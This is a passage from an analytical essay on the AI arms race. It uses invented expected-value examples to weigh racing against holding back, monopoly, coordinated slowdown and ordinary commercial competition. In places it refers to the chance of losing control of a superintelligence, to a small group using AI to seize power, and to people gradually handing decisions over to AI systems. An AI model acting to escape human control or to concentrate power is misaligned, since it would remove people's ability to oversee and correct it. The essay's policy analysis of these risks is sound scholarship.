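If it races, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 20%. Racing is worth

0.80 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.68

Racing comes out as the slightly better choice even though it makes a catastrophe four times as likely. A government could therefore agree that racing is dangerous whoever wins and still choose to race.

This result assumes that the rival does not respond. If the rival speeds up and cuts the government's chance of winning from 70% to 50%, racing is worth only 0.60. Racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of winning falls below about 66%, so even a weak response can reverse the decision. A strong response might also raise the chance of catastrophe, which would make racing even less attractive.

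The value of the rival's victory matters as much as the rival's response.

| Value of the rival's victory | Hold back | Race, no response | Race, rival responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

In this example, a government that considers a rival's victory as bad as human extinction should race whatever the rival does. If the rival responds, racing is the better choice only when the government values the rival's victory at less than about 0.12. Few people would value an authoritarian government's victory that low if it left most of humanity alive, because such a government might later reform or fall. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Someone who expects superintelligence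 to make a dictatorship permanent could reasonably disagree with Compton.

The rival may also be less careful. If a rival's victory carried a 20% chance of catastrophe even when the government held back, and the government's own victory carried only 5%, holding back would be worth 0.62. Racing would have a clearer advantage if the rival did not respond (0.68) but would still be slightly worse if it did (0.60).

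The government's own victory may be worth less than 1. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a small group would use the winning AI to seize power at home, and that this would be as bad as a rival's victory. The government's victory would then be worth 0.9. In the original example, racing would be worth 0.624 and holding back 0.627, so this risk alone is just enough to reverse the decision.

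Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building is then the better choice. But the 20% depends on diplomacy and monitoring as well as on China. If an agreement could bring it below 10%, the United States would do better to stop.

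These numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the answer, but they still show which disagreements matter. People who support racing have to believe that the rival will respond weakly, that the rival's victory would be close to the worst possible outcome, or that racing adds little danger.

### What "without a race" could mean

How much danger racing adds depends on what would replace it. One alternative is a monopoly, in which a single company or government builds the most advanced AI. A monopolist could take its time without worrying about being overtaken. But a small group would hold the power that Katzke and Futerman fear, and nobody else would have comparable AI to check its work or defend against its mistakes. Rendall and colleagues also warn that apparent success in controlling AI could make developers and governments complacent. A monopoly in one country would not end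 the race with another, and a worldwide monopoly would require either an agreement or someone to win the race.

Competitors could instead keep separate projects and agree on how fast to proceed. This would remove most of the pressure to cut corners and leave more time for laws and safety research. The parties could still cheat, and as algorithms improved, groups outside the agreement might eventually build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware. People could also misuse the systems that the agreement permits.

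Slower progress would also delay new medicines and other benefits. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a five-year delay would mean five million more deaths. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average among the eight billion people alive today. On these figures, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about a sixteenth of a percentage point, even without counting future generations.

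Arbel and Tokson describe a third arrangement, in which AI companies compete like companies in other industries. They expect development to continue under normal commercial pressure, with policies that let developers take the time to test their systems, at least to avoid lawsuits. Governments could then weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules, as they do for medicines and cars, without treating every delay as a defeat.

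Ordinary competition would remove the fear of national defeat and some of the secrecy, but many other dangers would remain. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outperform one that waits for people to approve them, so competition could still lead people to gradually hand over control. The least cautious developer could still cause a disaster on its own. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. If each had an independent 1% chance of releasing a dangerous system by mistake, the chance that at least one would do so would be just over half. Few of those projects could afford to build a leading model, but the danger grows with the number that can.

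Brundage's evidence of shorter testing comes from competition between companies. If Washington stopped describing AI as a race with China and changed nothing else, three American labs with almost equal models would still be competing and have a reason to hurry.
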